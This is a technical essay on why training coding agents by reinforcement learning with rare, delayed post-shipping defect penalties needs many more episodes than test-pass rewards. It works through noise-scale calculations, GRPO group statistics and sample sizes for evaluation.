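# Variance and sample cost of training coding agents on sparse, delayed defect rewards

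## What a defect reward is and how it would train a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that can read a request, search the code, edit files, run commands and submit a change by itself. Developers improve such agents by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward, and for coding agents it usually comes from running tests when the attempt ends. A *defect reward* would be a penalty applied after the change ships, when somebody finds that the change broke something.

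Suppose a retailer asks its coding agent to speed up the nightly job that merges duplicate customer records. The agent rewrites the comparison that decides which of two addresses is newer. The change passes all the project's tests, and a reviewer merges it. The new comparison ignores time zones, which does no harm while every record comes from one country. Two months later the retailer opens a branch abroad, and each night the job overwrites some current addresses with old ones. An engineer notices when parcels start coming back. A latent defect is a fault like this one, which passes the tests available at the time and is discovered later.

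Under a test-pass reward, the episode (one complete attempt, from the request to the submitted change) scores 1 on the same day, and training makes everything the agent did in it a little more likely, including the faulty comparison. Under a defect reward, the episode stays at 0 until the engineer traces the lost addresses back to it. Then it scores −1, and training makes the same actions less likely. Neither score identifies the time-zone mistake among the hundreds of steps in the episode, so the model can learn to avoid it only from the correlation between careless date handling and penalties over many episodes.

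Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used a plain test-pass reward to train an agent on 7,249 tasks from public Python repositories. The final patch earned 1 if it passed the task's validation tests and 0 if it did not, less a deduction for overlong attempts. Earlier steps earned nothing. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real GitHub issues, the model solved 11% on the first try before training, 20% after learning to imitate its own successful attempts, and 39% after reinforcement learning. These results show that the immediate test signal works, but the defect reward has no comparable record. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers up to December 2025 and sorted the rewards into test or compiler results, code coverage,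 similarity to a reference answer, retrieval quality and learned preferences. None of these categories covers what happens to a change after it ships.

### From a score to a changed model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its parameters $\theta$, billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ of each next action $a_t$ given the text in its context, $s_t$. The developer wants the parameters that maximize the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is an episode and $R(\tau)$ its reward.

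The obvious approach, differentiating the reward with respect to the parameters, fails at once, because a test suite or a corrupted database has no derivative. The way round it is to differentiate the *probability* of the episode. For any probability $p_\theta$, calculus gives $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$. The log-probability of an episode is a sum: one term for each action the model chose, plus terms for how the computer responded. The responses depend on the machine and not on $\theta$, so their gradients vanish. What remains, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it, is

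$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

This vector is the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to raise expected reward. Each $\nabla \log \pi$ points towards parameters that make one action more likely, and the reward says how far to go and with which sign. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, so the developer estimates it:

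1. Run a batch of $B$ episodes with the current version of the model.
2. Score each one.
3. Subtract a baseline $b$, the reward one would have expected anyway.
4. Multiply each difference $R - b$ by that episode's sum of log-probability gradients, average over the batch, and move the parameters a small step along the result.

Action sequences that did better than expected become more likely and the others less so. Then the loop starts again with the new model.

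An example with a single decision shows how a baseline reduces variance. Suppose an agent reads a function's callers before editing it in half of its episodes, and the tests pass 60% of the time when it does and 40% when it does not. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If the policy's one parameter is the log-odds of reading, $\nabla \log \pi$ is +0.5 when the agent reads and −0.5 when it does not. Without a baseline, an episode contributes +0.5 if the agent reads and passes (30% of the time), −0.5 if it passes without reading (20%), and 0 if it fails. The average is 0.05, which correctly makes reading more likely, and the variance is 0.1225. With the average reward of 0.5 subtracted as a baseline, each episode contributes +0.25 60% of the time and −0.25 otherwise. The variance falls to 0.06, but the average is still 0.05 because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero, so subtracting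 a constant multiple of it does not change the expected gradient.

In practice, training methods differ mostly in how they calculate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which calculates it from several attempts at the same task. The developer runs, say, ten attempts, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the ten pass, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each pass gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If all ten score the same, their advantages are all zero and the group provides no training signal. Golubev and colleagues, who used ten attempts per task and a variant of GRPO, discarded such groups. GRPO suits test rewards, since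 the developer can test ten patches in ten sandboxes, but it suits defect rewards less well because a project normally ships only one change per task, so the other nine have no chance to cause damage.

The older alternative is a critic, a second model that predicts the reward still to come from any point in an episode. Its prediction serves as a baseline that adapts to the situation. It also gives early estimates, so if the predicted chance of passing drops from 0.5 to 0.3 after one careless edit, training can assign the −0.2 to that edit instead of spreading it over the whole episode. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the usual method with a critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the model in training, which is why GRPO saves so much by not using one. A critic also makes mistakes. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026)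 in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, relying more on the critic's predictions in place of actual outcomes makes the gradient estimate vary less, but it also lets the critic's errors bias the estimate more, and running extra episodes does not correct that bias.

### The noise scale and the number of episodes

In the example above, the true gradient was 0.05, but each episode contributed either +0.25 or −0.25, and two episodes in five pushed the parameter the wrong way. Training works only because the average over many episodes approaches the true gradient. The question for a defect reward is how many episodes that takes.

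Let $g$ be the true gradient and $V$ the variance of a one-episode estimate, summed over all parameters. The noise scale is

$$\nu = \frac{V}{\lVert g \rVert^2}.$$

For the toy agent, $\nu$ is 0.06 / 0.0025 = 24 with the baseline and 49 without. Averaging over $B$ independent episodes divides the variance by $B$, so the squared error of the batch estimate, relative to the squared length of the gradient, is $\nu/B$. With the baseline, a batch of 24 episodes gives an estimate whose typical error is as large as the gradient itself. Reducing the relative squared error to a tenth takes 240 episodes. For any fixed relative accuracy, the batch size must grow in proportion to $\nu$.

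Smaller batches do not get round this. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, whose definition of the noise scale Wei and colleagues build on, showed that a well-chosen step from a batch of $B$ achieves a fraction $1/(1+\nu/B)$ of the progress that a noise-free step would. If a noise-free run needs $S_{\min}$ steps, a real one therefore needs about $S_{\min}(1 + \nu/B)$ steps, which comes to

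$$E = S_{\min}\,(B + \nu)$$

episodes in total. Take $\nu = 1{,}000$ and $S_{\min} = 100$. Batches of 1,000 need 200 steps and 200,000 episodes. Batches of 100 need 1,100 steps and 110,000 episodes. No batch size brings the total below 100,000, and a reward with ten times the noise scale raises that floor to a million.

The raw variance $V$ alone is a poor guide to how many episodes the developer needs. Multiplying every reward by ten raises both the variance and the squared gradient a hundredfold, so the developer needs exactly as many episodes as before. If reading the callers moves the pass rate only from 49% to 51%, instead of from 40% to 60%, the variance barely changes, from 0.0600 to 0.0625. But the gradient falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the noise scale rises from 24 to about 2,500.

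Defect rewards have lower raw variance than intuition suggests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes the higher variance under sparse rewards to scores that are 0 or 1 and do not cluster closely. That is a fair comparison with graded scores, but the variance of a yes-or-no reward also depends on how often the outcome happens. It is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a test that passes half the time and 0.0196 for a defect penalty that occurs 2% of the time, or about thirteen times less. If training on the defect penalty still needs more samples, the cause must be the denominator of the noise scale.

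The formula's derivation assumes a well-tuned step size and a landscape that curves equally in all directions, which McCandlish and colleagues call unrealistic. They still found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude, on tasks where that batch ranged from 20 (a small image model) to over ten million (the video game Dota 2). They also expected sparse rewards and long horizons to raise the noise scale. Wei and colleagues measured GRPO's noise scale in two simulated control problems and found values from 13 for swinging a pendulum over 5 actions to 4,032 for a running robot over 200 actions. They also trained coding agents but did not measure gradients there. An absolute figure for a coding agent would therefore be a guess, but one can reason more confidently about the ratio between the noise scales of two rewards for the same agent.

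### The running example and its defect rate

The calculations need numbers to work on, and the following are assumptions:

- Half of all episodes end in a change that passes the available tests.
- Of those changes, 2% cause a defect that somebody finds within about 90 days.
- Training should bring the 2% down to 1%.

The defect rate $p = 0.02$ counts only changes that pass their tests, since a change that fails does not ship. Out of 100 episodes, 50 pass and one of those has a latent defect. The 50% pass rate is a reasonable assumption because developers select tasks to keep the rate away from 0% and 100%. For example, Golubev and colleagues trained their agent with reinforcement learning in two stages, and for the second they dropped the tasks it had never solved and those it had solved two-thirds of the time.

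The 2% needs more justification. None of the studies below measured exactly this quantity, but several measured something close to it by following agents' changes after the merge. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, took pull requests (changes submitted for merging) from popular open-source projects and looked for later pull requests that repaired them. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for signs that somebody had undone the change. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, counted undone commits, the smaller units that make up a change.

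| Study | What counts as a failure | Window | Agents | Humans, same projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | A later pull request fixes a fault in this one | 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Kraishan | A revert message appears on the file the change altered most | 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Somebody reverts the commit | None given | 1.1% (Claude Code), 1.38% (OpenHands), 0.17% (Aider) | 1.6%, 1.03%, 0.90% |

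The first row comes closest to a defect rate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues began with every later fix that touched one of the same files, which flagged 22.9% of 4,505 merged agent changes. Two human annotators then checked a sample, and a language model checked the rest. The model agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other. Only 4.5% of the changes had needed a later fix to the change itself, or 4.1% after allowing for the model's errors. That is roughly twice the assumed 2%, over a period a third as long. The 3.68% in the table covers the shorter period that the human changes share.

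Still, a follow-up fix doesn't necessarily mean that anything broke for a user. It can tidy an oversight that the author already knew about, and the study did not require the original change to have passed a relevant test suite. The 2% figure is about right if half of the fixes concern faults like the one that lost the retailer's addresses, but several times too high if only one in ten does. It could also be too low, because the 30-day limit excludes faults that surface later and a search through pull requests misses repairs committed directly.

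The drop from 22.9% to 4.5% is also a reason to discount Kraishan's higher figures. A revert message on the same file may refer to someone else's change, and nobody checked the cases individually. The commit-level rates probably understate the share of changes that are defective, because one change often includes several commits and most repairs aren't reverts. A defect rate between 1% and 5% fits this evidence reasonably well. The 2% figure is in the lower part of that range, and would be high only if we counted just the defects that cause serious damage.

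The evidence conflicts on whether agents do better or worse than people. Within the same repositories, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the fault and finds a *lower* share of such commits in agents' pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus found the same with a coarser version of this tracing. The ranking of individual agents also depends on the measure. OpenAI's Codex has the highest rate of verified fixes among the five agents, at 5.5%, but the lowest revert rate, even though the two studies that measured these rates draw on the same collection of pull requests. A reward based on one of these records would therefore train an agent towards that record's definition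 of a defect.

A merge is weak evidence that a change is sound. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a static analyser over 1,210 merged bug-fix changes by agents and found that new bugs were less common than untidy code but often severe. The pull requests in the table date from December 2024 to July 2025, so today's agents may perform differently. If the ratio of human to agent defect rates is 2.34 to 3.68, the human rate in the running example is about 1.3%. Getting the agent to 1% would put its defect rate slightly below that of the people whose projects it works on.

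### Four separate difficulties

People often use "sparse and delayed" to describe several properties of a reward that have different causes and need different remedies. Golubev and colleagues list sparse, delayed rewards among the obstacles for their agent. By "delayed" they meant that the agent took a long sequence of actions before receiving any score, although the tests ran as soon as the episode ended.

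Defects are rare, so in the running example 98 of every 100 test-passing changes receive the same score. This would be true even if an oracle reported every defect without error as soon as the change was submitted.

*Distance in decisions.* The retailer's agent made hundreds of choices and one of them was wrong, but the penalty applies to the whole episode. The horizon is the number of decisions that share the credit or blame from one reward. A test-pass reward also applies to a whole episode, without separating the good decisions from the bad. A defect can lengthen the horizon further when a later change, perhaps by another author, triggers it.

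Defect rewards can contain label noise. The engineer might have blamed last week's database upgrade, or the customers might never have complained. The training record then marks a defective episode as clean, or a clean one as defective. Common faults can be mislabeled as easily as rare ones.

The address job illustrates calendar delay, because it did no visible harm for two months. Even if the engineer had then named the right change and the exact line, the developer would already have been training a different version of the model from the one that wrote it.

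## Why rare defects give a weak gradient

Even if an oracle reported every latent defect immediately and without error, 49 of every 50 test-passing changes would get the same score. The counts that follow cover only test-passing episodes, so an agent that passes half the time needs twice as many attempts.

### The gradient shrinks faster than the noise

The toy agent reads a function's callers in half of its episodes. Reading raises its pass rate from 40% to 60%, which multiplies the odds of passing by 2.25. Suppose reading also divides the odds of a latent defect by 2.25, and the average defect rate is 2%. The agent then causes a defect in 2.76% of the changes it makes without reading and in 1.24% of those it makes after reading.

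With a penalty of −1 and the average reward as the baseline, the variance of a one-episode gradient estimate is 0.0049, about a twelfth of the 0.06 under the test-pass reward. The true gradient also falls, from 0.05 to 0.0038, which is about a thirteenth of its size under the test-pass reward. Because the noise scale is the variance divided by the square of the gradient, it rises from 24 to about 340.

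The same thing happens more generally if training acts on the log-odds of a defect, $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla f.$$

Changing the log-odds by 0.1 changes a 50% defect rate by 2.5 percentage points, but a 2% rate by only 0.2 points. The length of the mean gradient therefore scales with $p(1-p)$.

For the variance, let $\Gamma$ be the average squared length of an episode's sum of log-probability gradients. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, a paper on training models to reason about images, write the variance under the best baseline as the variance of the reward times $\Gamma$. For a yes-or-no reward that is $p(1-p)\,\Gamma$. The factorisation needs the length of the sum to be unrelated to the reward, which is nearly true of a long episode, where one careless date comparison is a small part of hundreds of steps. It also ignores the squared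 mean gradient, which is tiny by comparison. Putting the two together,

$$\nu \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\Gamma}{p^2(1-p)^2\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2} = \frac{\Gamma}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The same agent produces the episodes under either reward, so $\Gamma$ cancels when we compare their noise scales. If $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ is also the same, a defect reward has $0.25/(p(1-p))$ times the noise scale of a test-pass reward with a 50% pass rate, where $p$ is the defect rate. That is about 13 times at a defect rate of 2% and 250 times at 0.1%. The toy agent's ratio is slightly higher, at 14, because the formula assumes that each habit has only a small effect. Only the variance term comes from Leng and colleagues. We calculated the ratio from the stated assumptions and did not measure it.

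The factor also grows as training succeeds. It reaches 25 when the agent meets the 1% target, so the last part of the improvement requires the most samples.

The factor of 13 is a rough estimate. Its weakest assumption is that $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ is equal for the two rewards, meaning that a given change to the model moves the odds of a defect as much as it moves the odds of passing the tests. The noise scale depends on the square of this norm. If most latent defects came from one bad habit, such as careless date handling, the norm might be twice as large for the defect reward, and the factor would drop to about 3. If they came from many unrelated mistakes, the norm might be half as large, and the factor would rise to about 51. The second case seems more likely, since a project's tests tend to cover the mistakes that keep recurring.

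Leng and colleagues instead assume that the squared length of the gradient is at least some fixed multiple of the reward variance. The noise scale then has a ceiling that doesn't depend on $p$, so it would not grow without limit as defects become rarer. This assumption is reasonable for problems that a model solves a third or two-thirds of the time, but it conflicts with the log-odds assumption when $p$ is small, because $p^2(1-p)^2$ eventually falls below any fixed multiple of $p(1-p)$.

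A one-step episode is a useful check because its noise scale can be calculated exactly. Suppose the agent chooses once whether to commit the mistake, and its only parameter is the log-odds of committing it. The noise scale is then $1/(p(1-p)) - 4$, or 47 at a defect rate of $p = 2\%$. Language models choose tokens through a function of this kind, the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, so the log-odds assumption looks like the better one for rare mistakes.

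### Experiments with low-variance and rare rewards

The calculation so far concerns noise, which a developer could in principle average away. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied what happens with no noise at all. They analysed a language model that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, and built on an earlier result that the gradient vanishes as the variance of the reward goes to zero. A vanishing gradient alone wouldn't prove that learning is slow, since the gradient might grow quickly once training got going. They showed that the higher derivatives vanish too, which rules this out. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

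$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

The lower bound on time is 2.3 times as high for a defect penalty at a 2% rate as for a test that passes half the time, and 6.3 times as high at a 0.1% rate. These factors are modest, but the true time may be much longer than the bound.

A developer could restore the variance by raising the penalty from 1 to about 3.6, which would make the landscape steeper. This would not change the noise scale, because the noise scale doesn't depend on the size of the penalty.

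In an experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, to answer general chat prompts under seven rewards, all normalized to the same scale. One reward, the ground truth, came from a strong existing reward model. Five came from reward models that they trained to imitate it, with varying success. They made the seventh by moving the ground truth's scores for different answers closer together without changing their order. This reward ranked answers with perfect accuracy, but its variance was 0.111, against 0.256 for the ground truth and 0.314 to 0.630 for the five imitations.

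The squeezed reward raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Over the first pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on the model's own answers correlated negatively with both increases. The exact correlations don't mean much, because the experiment compared only seven rewards, one of them designed to demonstrate this effect. It also used graded scores for chat answers, so it doesn't test rare penalties directly. However, it shows that a reward can be free of errors and still train a model slowly, and the oracle's defect reward may be such a reward.

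In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021) used a simulated game to test the effect of rarity alone. An agent meets one potential partner at a time, decides how much to invest and whether to cooperate, and earns at most 50 points from a single successful partnership, which ends the episode. Each partner is open to cooperation with probability $p$. Otherwise the reward is zero whatever the agent does. The researchers set $p$ to 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and lengthened the episodes in proportion, so that an agent could always expect up to 100 meetings with partners open to cooperation. They ran each algorithm 24 times at each setting, with 200,000 episodes per run.

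Two of the algorithms were versions of PPO, the policy-gradient method with a critic, and differed in whether the network was small or large. The third was CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that tries random variations of the parameters and shifts towards those that score well. When every partner was cooperative, all three had similar median scores, between 45.6 and 47.6. When only one in ten partners was cooperative, CMA-ES still averaged 46.2, while PPO fell to 35.7 with the large network and 24.9 with the small one.

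The number of useful meetings per episode stayed the same, so a shortage of them can't explain the drop. PPO updated its parameters after every 4,000 time steps, so at $p = 0.1$ a typical update drew on a tenth as many useful meetings, among many more that carried no reward. This is consistent with rarity weakening each gradient estimate. The result doesn't confirm the $1/(p(1-p))$ formula, though, because the rare events lay within an episode and happened regardless of what the agent did, whereas the agent's own actions cause latent defects. The result also doesn't justify using evolution strategies for defect rewards, because CMA-ES scored whole episodes, and the design guaranteed that these were equally informative at every $p$. With a defect reward, 49 episodes in 50 have the same score, so CMA-ES would have the same trouble telling good parameters from bad ones.

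### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

Under GRPO, rarity has a more visible effect, because a group of attempts teaches nothing when all its rewards agree. Suppose the oracle can judge all $G$ attempts, although a real project would ship only one. If the attempts are independent and each has probability $p$ of a defect, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

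| Defect rate | Noise scale relative to a 50% reward | Groups of eight with mixed outcomes | Episodes per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99% | 8 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 57% | 14 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 34% | 24 |
| 2% | 13 | 15% | 54 |
| 1% | 25 | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 0.8% | 1,004 |

Larger groups are more often mixed but use more episodes. With 64 attempts at a 2% defect rate, 73% of groups are mixed, so it takes an average of 88 episodes to get one mixed group. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that this average is at least one divided by the probability of the rarer outcome for any group size, which is 50 episodes here.

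Multiplying the columns of the table together would be wrong, because they describe the same scarcity. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the success-failure pairs in a group and shows that the expected number is $G(G-1)\,p(1-p)$. A group of eight has 14 such pairs on average at a 50% rate and 1.1 at 2%, which is again a factor of 13. Counting only mixed groups would miss part of that gap, because mixed groups are 6.7 times rarer at 2% and also contain about half as many pairs on average.

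A lone defect in a group of eight attempts gets a very large weight. If a clean attempt scores 0 and a defective one −1, the group's average is −0.125 and its standard deviation is 0.33. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the defective attempt has an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the seven clean ones +0.38. *sGPO* (2026) derives the opposite case, in which a lone success among $G$ attempts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, the largest possible for a success in a group of that size.

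If all tasks have a 2% defect rate, the division makes almost no difference. About 93% of the mixed groups contain exactly one defect, so the division multiplies nearly every useful gradient by the same factor of three. Like a larger step size, this increases the noise as much as the signal.

The division matters when a batch also contains groups with balanced outcomes. It doubles the advantages in a four-to-four group and triples those in a seven-to-one group, so the lopsided groups have more influence on the update. A developer who cares more about rare defects than about ordinary test failures may want that. But a lopsided group is a poor basis for an update, since seven-eighths of its total squared advantage comes from the one defective attempt. The update makes everything peculiar to that attempt less likely, including harmless choices of file order or variable names. If the engineer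 blamed the wrong change, that error also gets the maximum weight.

Developers of coding agents disagree on whether to divide by the standard deviation. *SWE-Master* (2026) omits the division so that task difficulty doesn't bias the updates, and Zhu and colleagues also omit it. The baseline method in *FC-SWE* (2026) compares each attempt with the other attempts in its group and divides by the standard deviation of those others. If the others all get the same reward, their standard deviation is zero and the method doesn't divide. In a group of eight with one failure, the failure therefore gets −1, while each of the seven successes gets +0.38. For a defect reward, omitting the division seems the safer default, because the developer can then set the weight of rare defects explicitly through the penalty.

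### How often real training groups are silent

Groups without a signal are common even under test-pass rewards. Zhu and colleagues trained coding agents with 14 and 32 billion parameters on batches of 64 tasks, with eight attempts at each task. On average, only 25.9 of the 64 groups contained both successes and failures for the smaller model, and 30.9 for the larger, so about 60% and 52% of groups gave no signal. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repair bugs that another copy of the model had planted, with four attempts at each bug. Every attempt failed in 47 of the 63 groups and succeeded in three, so only 13 groups gave a signal.

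If every task had a 25% pass rate, 90% of groups of eight would be mixed. The measured shares are much lower, probably because tasks differ so much in difficulty that a model solves some every time and others never. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* proves that such differences always raise the share of silent groups above what the average rate implies. The same would apply to defects. If a fifth of all tasks had a 10% defect rate and the rest had none, the average would still be 2%, but only 11% of groups would be mixed instead of 15%. Within the risky fifth, however, 57% of groups would be mixed, so a developer who could recognise those tasks in advance could oversample them to see rare defects more often.

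The share of silent groups also changes during training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), about 90% of groups failed completely at the start of a run with a sparse reward, and the share fell as the model improved. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged 16,882 steps of ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems and found that silence affected 54% of steps early in training and 62% late. A defect reward is more like the *EP-GRPO* case, because most attempts succeed from the start and training makes defects, the informative outcome, even rarer.

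Silent groups slow training, and Zhu and colleagues have some of the best evidence for this in coding agents. They started new attempts partway through old ones, using the opening of a successful attempt on hard tasks and of a failed attempt on easy tasks, so that about half of the new attempts would pass. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the number of mixed groups rose from 25.9 to 36.7, and the model matched the ordinary run's best score after 170 steps instead of 300. In a smaller experiment on mathematics, they compared a fixed restart point with one adjusted to keep the pass rate near half. The fixed version produced more mixed groups (85 out of 128, against 80) but needed 131 steps, against 110 for the adjusted version. So the balance of passes and failures within groups seems to matter as well as the number of mixed groups, as the $p(1-p)$ formula predicts. However, these were single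 training runs, and restarting partway also changes what the model trains on.

Developers usually handle groups that give no gradient with dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* (2025) introduced. They discard every group whose attempts all pass or all fail and keep drawing new tasks until the batch is full of mixed groups. This restores a steady batch size. But as *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out, developers discard a group only after all its attempts have finished, when they have already used the compute to run them.

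*Prism-GRPO* (2026) shows that the number of groups drawn to get one mixed group follows a geometric distribution with mean $1/q$. Filling a batch of 64 mixed groups of eight takes about 520 episodes at a 50% rate, 3,400 at 2% and 64,000 at 0.1%. Discarded groups waste computing time when the reward is for passing tests, but with a real defect reward, each one would also mean that somebody had shipped eight changes and watched them for months.

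Studies differ on whether dynamic sampling speeds up training. *DAPO* reports that training with it reached the same performance faster. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it used more compute and limited accuracy after about step 75. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that on hard problems it strengthens the learning signal from the many failures more than the signal from the few successes. With rare defects, the same effect would strengthen the reward for clean attempts rather than the penalty for defective ones.

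The last worry is probably overstated, because silent groups contribute nothing to the gradient. For any one task, dropping them multiplies the average gradient by $1/q$ and leaves its direction unchanged. Dynamic sampling can change the mix of tasks, though. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) notes that dynamic sampling discards very hard and very easy problems almost every time, which concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. With a defect reward, it would concentrate training on the tasks where the agent breaks things most often.

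Using a baseline other than the group's own average can also avoid silent groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) shows that with a fixed reference value, a group in which every attempt fails still provides a gradient on average. With the overall average as the baseline, every clean attempt would get +0.02 and every defective one −0.98, so no group would be silent. But the gain is small. Most groups are silent because defects are rare, and a better baseline doesn't make defects more frequent. If all tasks have the same defect rate, comparing each attempt with the other seven raises the noise scale by only a seventh over a baseline that is known exactly.

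### Information per episode

Information theory gives a limit that doesn't depend on the training method. The most that a yes-or-no outcome can reveal, on average, is its entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which Zhu and colleagues also use as a measure of the learning signal. A test that passes half the time provides at most 1 bit per episode. At a defect rate of 2% the maximum is 0.14 bits, and at 0.1% it is 0.011. Nearly all episodes are clean and reveal about 0.03 bits each, because everyone expected that outcome. A defect reveals 5.6 bits, but the developer sees one only every 50 episodes.

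Measured by entropy, a 2% defect reward carries a seventh as much information as a test-pass reward. Entropy measures how much an ideal learner could learn from the outcome. The noise scale, which gives a factor of 13 instead, measures how well one particular method, the policy gradient, can use it. Researchers dispute whether such bit counts predict how much training an agent needs, and the entropy bound is best used as a check that the problem doesn't come from GRPO or a poor choice of baseline.

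### Telling whether training worked

Rarity also makes it expensive to find out whether an agent has improved. Suppose the developer wants to compare the original version, with a defect rate of 2%, and a trained version at 1%. A standard statistical test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when the rates are equal, and should detect the real difference 80% of the time. The number of episodes needed from each version is

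$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 2{,}300.$$

The developer would then expect 46 defects from the old version and 23 from the new one. With 500 episodes each, the developer would expect 10 and 5, and the new version would show at least as many defects as the old one about one time in eight.

Halving the defect rate from 2% to 1% roughly halves the odds of a defect. The same change in the odds would take a test failure rate from 50% to 33%, and detecting that would take about 130 episodes per version. Detecting the drop in the defect rate takes about 18 times as many, a ratio that lies between the noise factors of 13 at 2% and 25 at 1%. For a more serious kind of defect that occurs in 0.1% of changes, confirming a drop to 0.05% would take about 47,000 episodes per version.

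The training runs in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) each lasted 80 steps, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per step, or 10,240 episodes in total. Comparing two versions of the agent in the running example takes 4,600 test-passing episodes, which requires about 9,200 attempts, nearly as many as one of those runs. A developer can score a few hundred test results every few steps and stop when progress stalls. With a 2% defect rate, however, the developer would spend most of a run of that length unable to tell whether the defect reward was working, even with an instant and infallible oracle.

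## Why distant consequences make the gradient noisier

A penalty for the retailer's faulty date comparison also discourages the harmless decisions in the same episode, such as the order in which the agent opened the files. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which decisions deserve the reward or the blame. The basic policy gradient doesn't distinguish between these decisions and relies on averaging over many episodes, in which the effects of the harmless ones cancel out.

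### The noise from irrelevant decisions

The toy agent shows how much averaging this takes. Suppose that besides deciding whether to read a function's callers, it makes other yes-or-no choices that have no effect on the tests. It goes each way half the time, and each choice has its own parameter. With the average reward as the baseline, every irrelevant choice contributes +0.25 or −0.25 at random to the gradient estimate. That adds 0.0625 to the variance and nothing to the true gradient, which stays at 0.05. With $H$ choices per episode, the noise scale is

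$$\nu = \frac{0.06 + 0.0625\,(H-1)}{0.0025} = 25H - 1.$$

It is 24 for a single choice, as before, about 2,500 for 100 choices and about 7,500 for 300.

An agent rarely chooses between two equally likely options. If it chooses one option 99% of the time, the variance of $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.0099 instead of 0.25, so the choice adds about a 25th as much noise. Many tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, are almost forced by the text before them. The number of tokens in an episode therefore overstates its horizon.

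The noise scale also gives harmless noise the same weight as harmful noise. In the toy agent, a random change to a parameter that affects only an irrelevant choice doesn't lower the reward. A language model has no separate parameters for such choices, though, so an update that discourages a harmless file order can also disturb useful behaviour.

The same calculation for the toy agent's defect reward gives a noise scale of about $340H$. The ratio between the two rewards' noise scales is still about 14 at any episode length, because each reward is a single score applied to all the same decisions. Longer episodes require more samples under either reward, so length alone is not a reason to prefer test results. Distance becomes a special problem for the defect reward only after the episode ends, when other events start to affect the outcome.

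### Linear and cubic bounds

Wei and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an estimator without a baseline. They assume that the total reward lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the episode's length, and that the expected squared length of $\nabla \log \pi$ at any one step is at most some constant $C$. The proof has four steps:

1. Whatever has happened so far, the expected value of $\nabla \log \pi$ for the next action is zero, because the action probabilities always sum to one.
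2. The terms for different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and the expected squared length of their sum is at most $CH$.
3. Multiplying the sum by a reward no larger than 1 cannot make it longer, so the variance $V$ is at most $CH$.
4. Dividing by the squared length of the true gradient gives $\nu \le CH/\lVert g\rVert^2 - 1$.

A defect penalty between −1 and 0 satisfies the same bound, since only the size of the reward matters.

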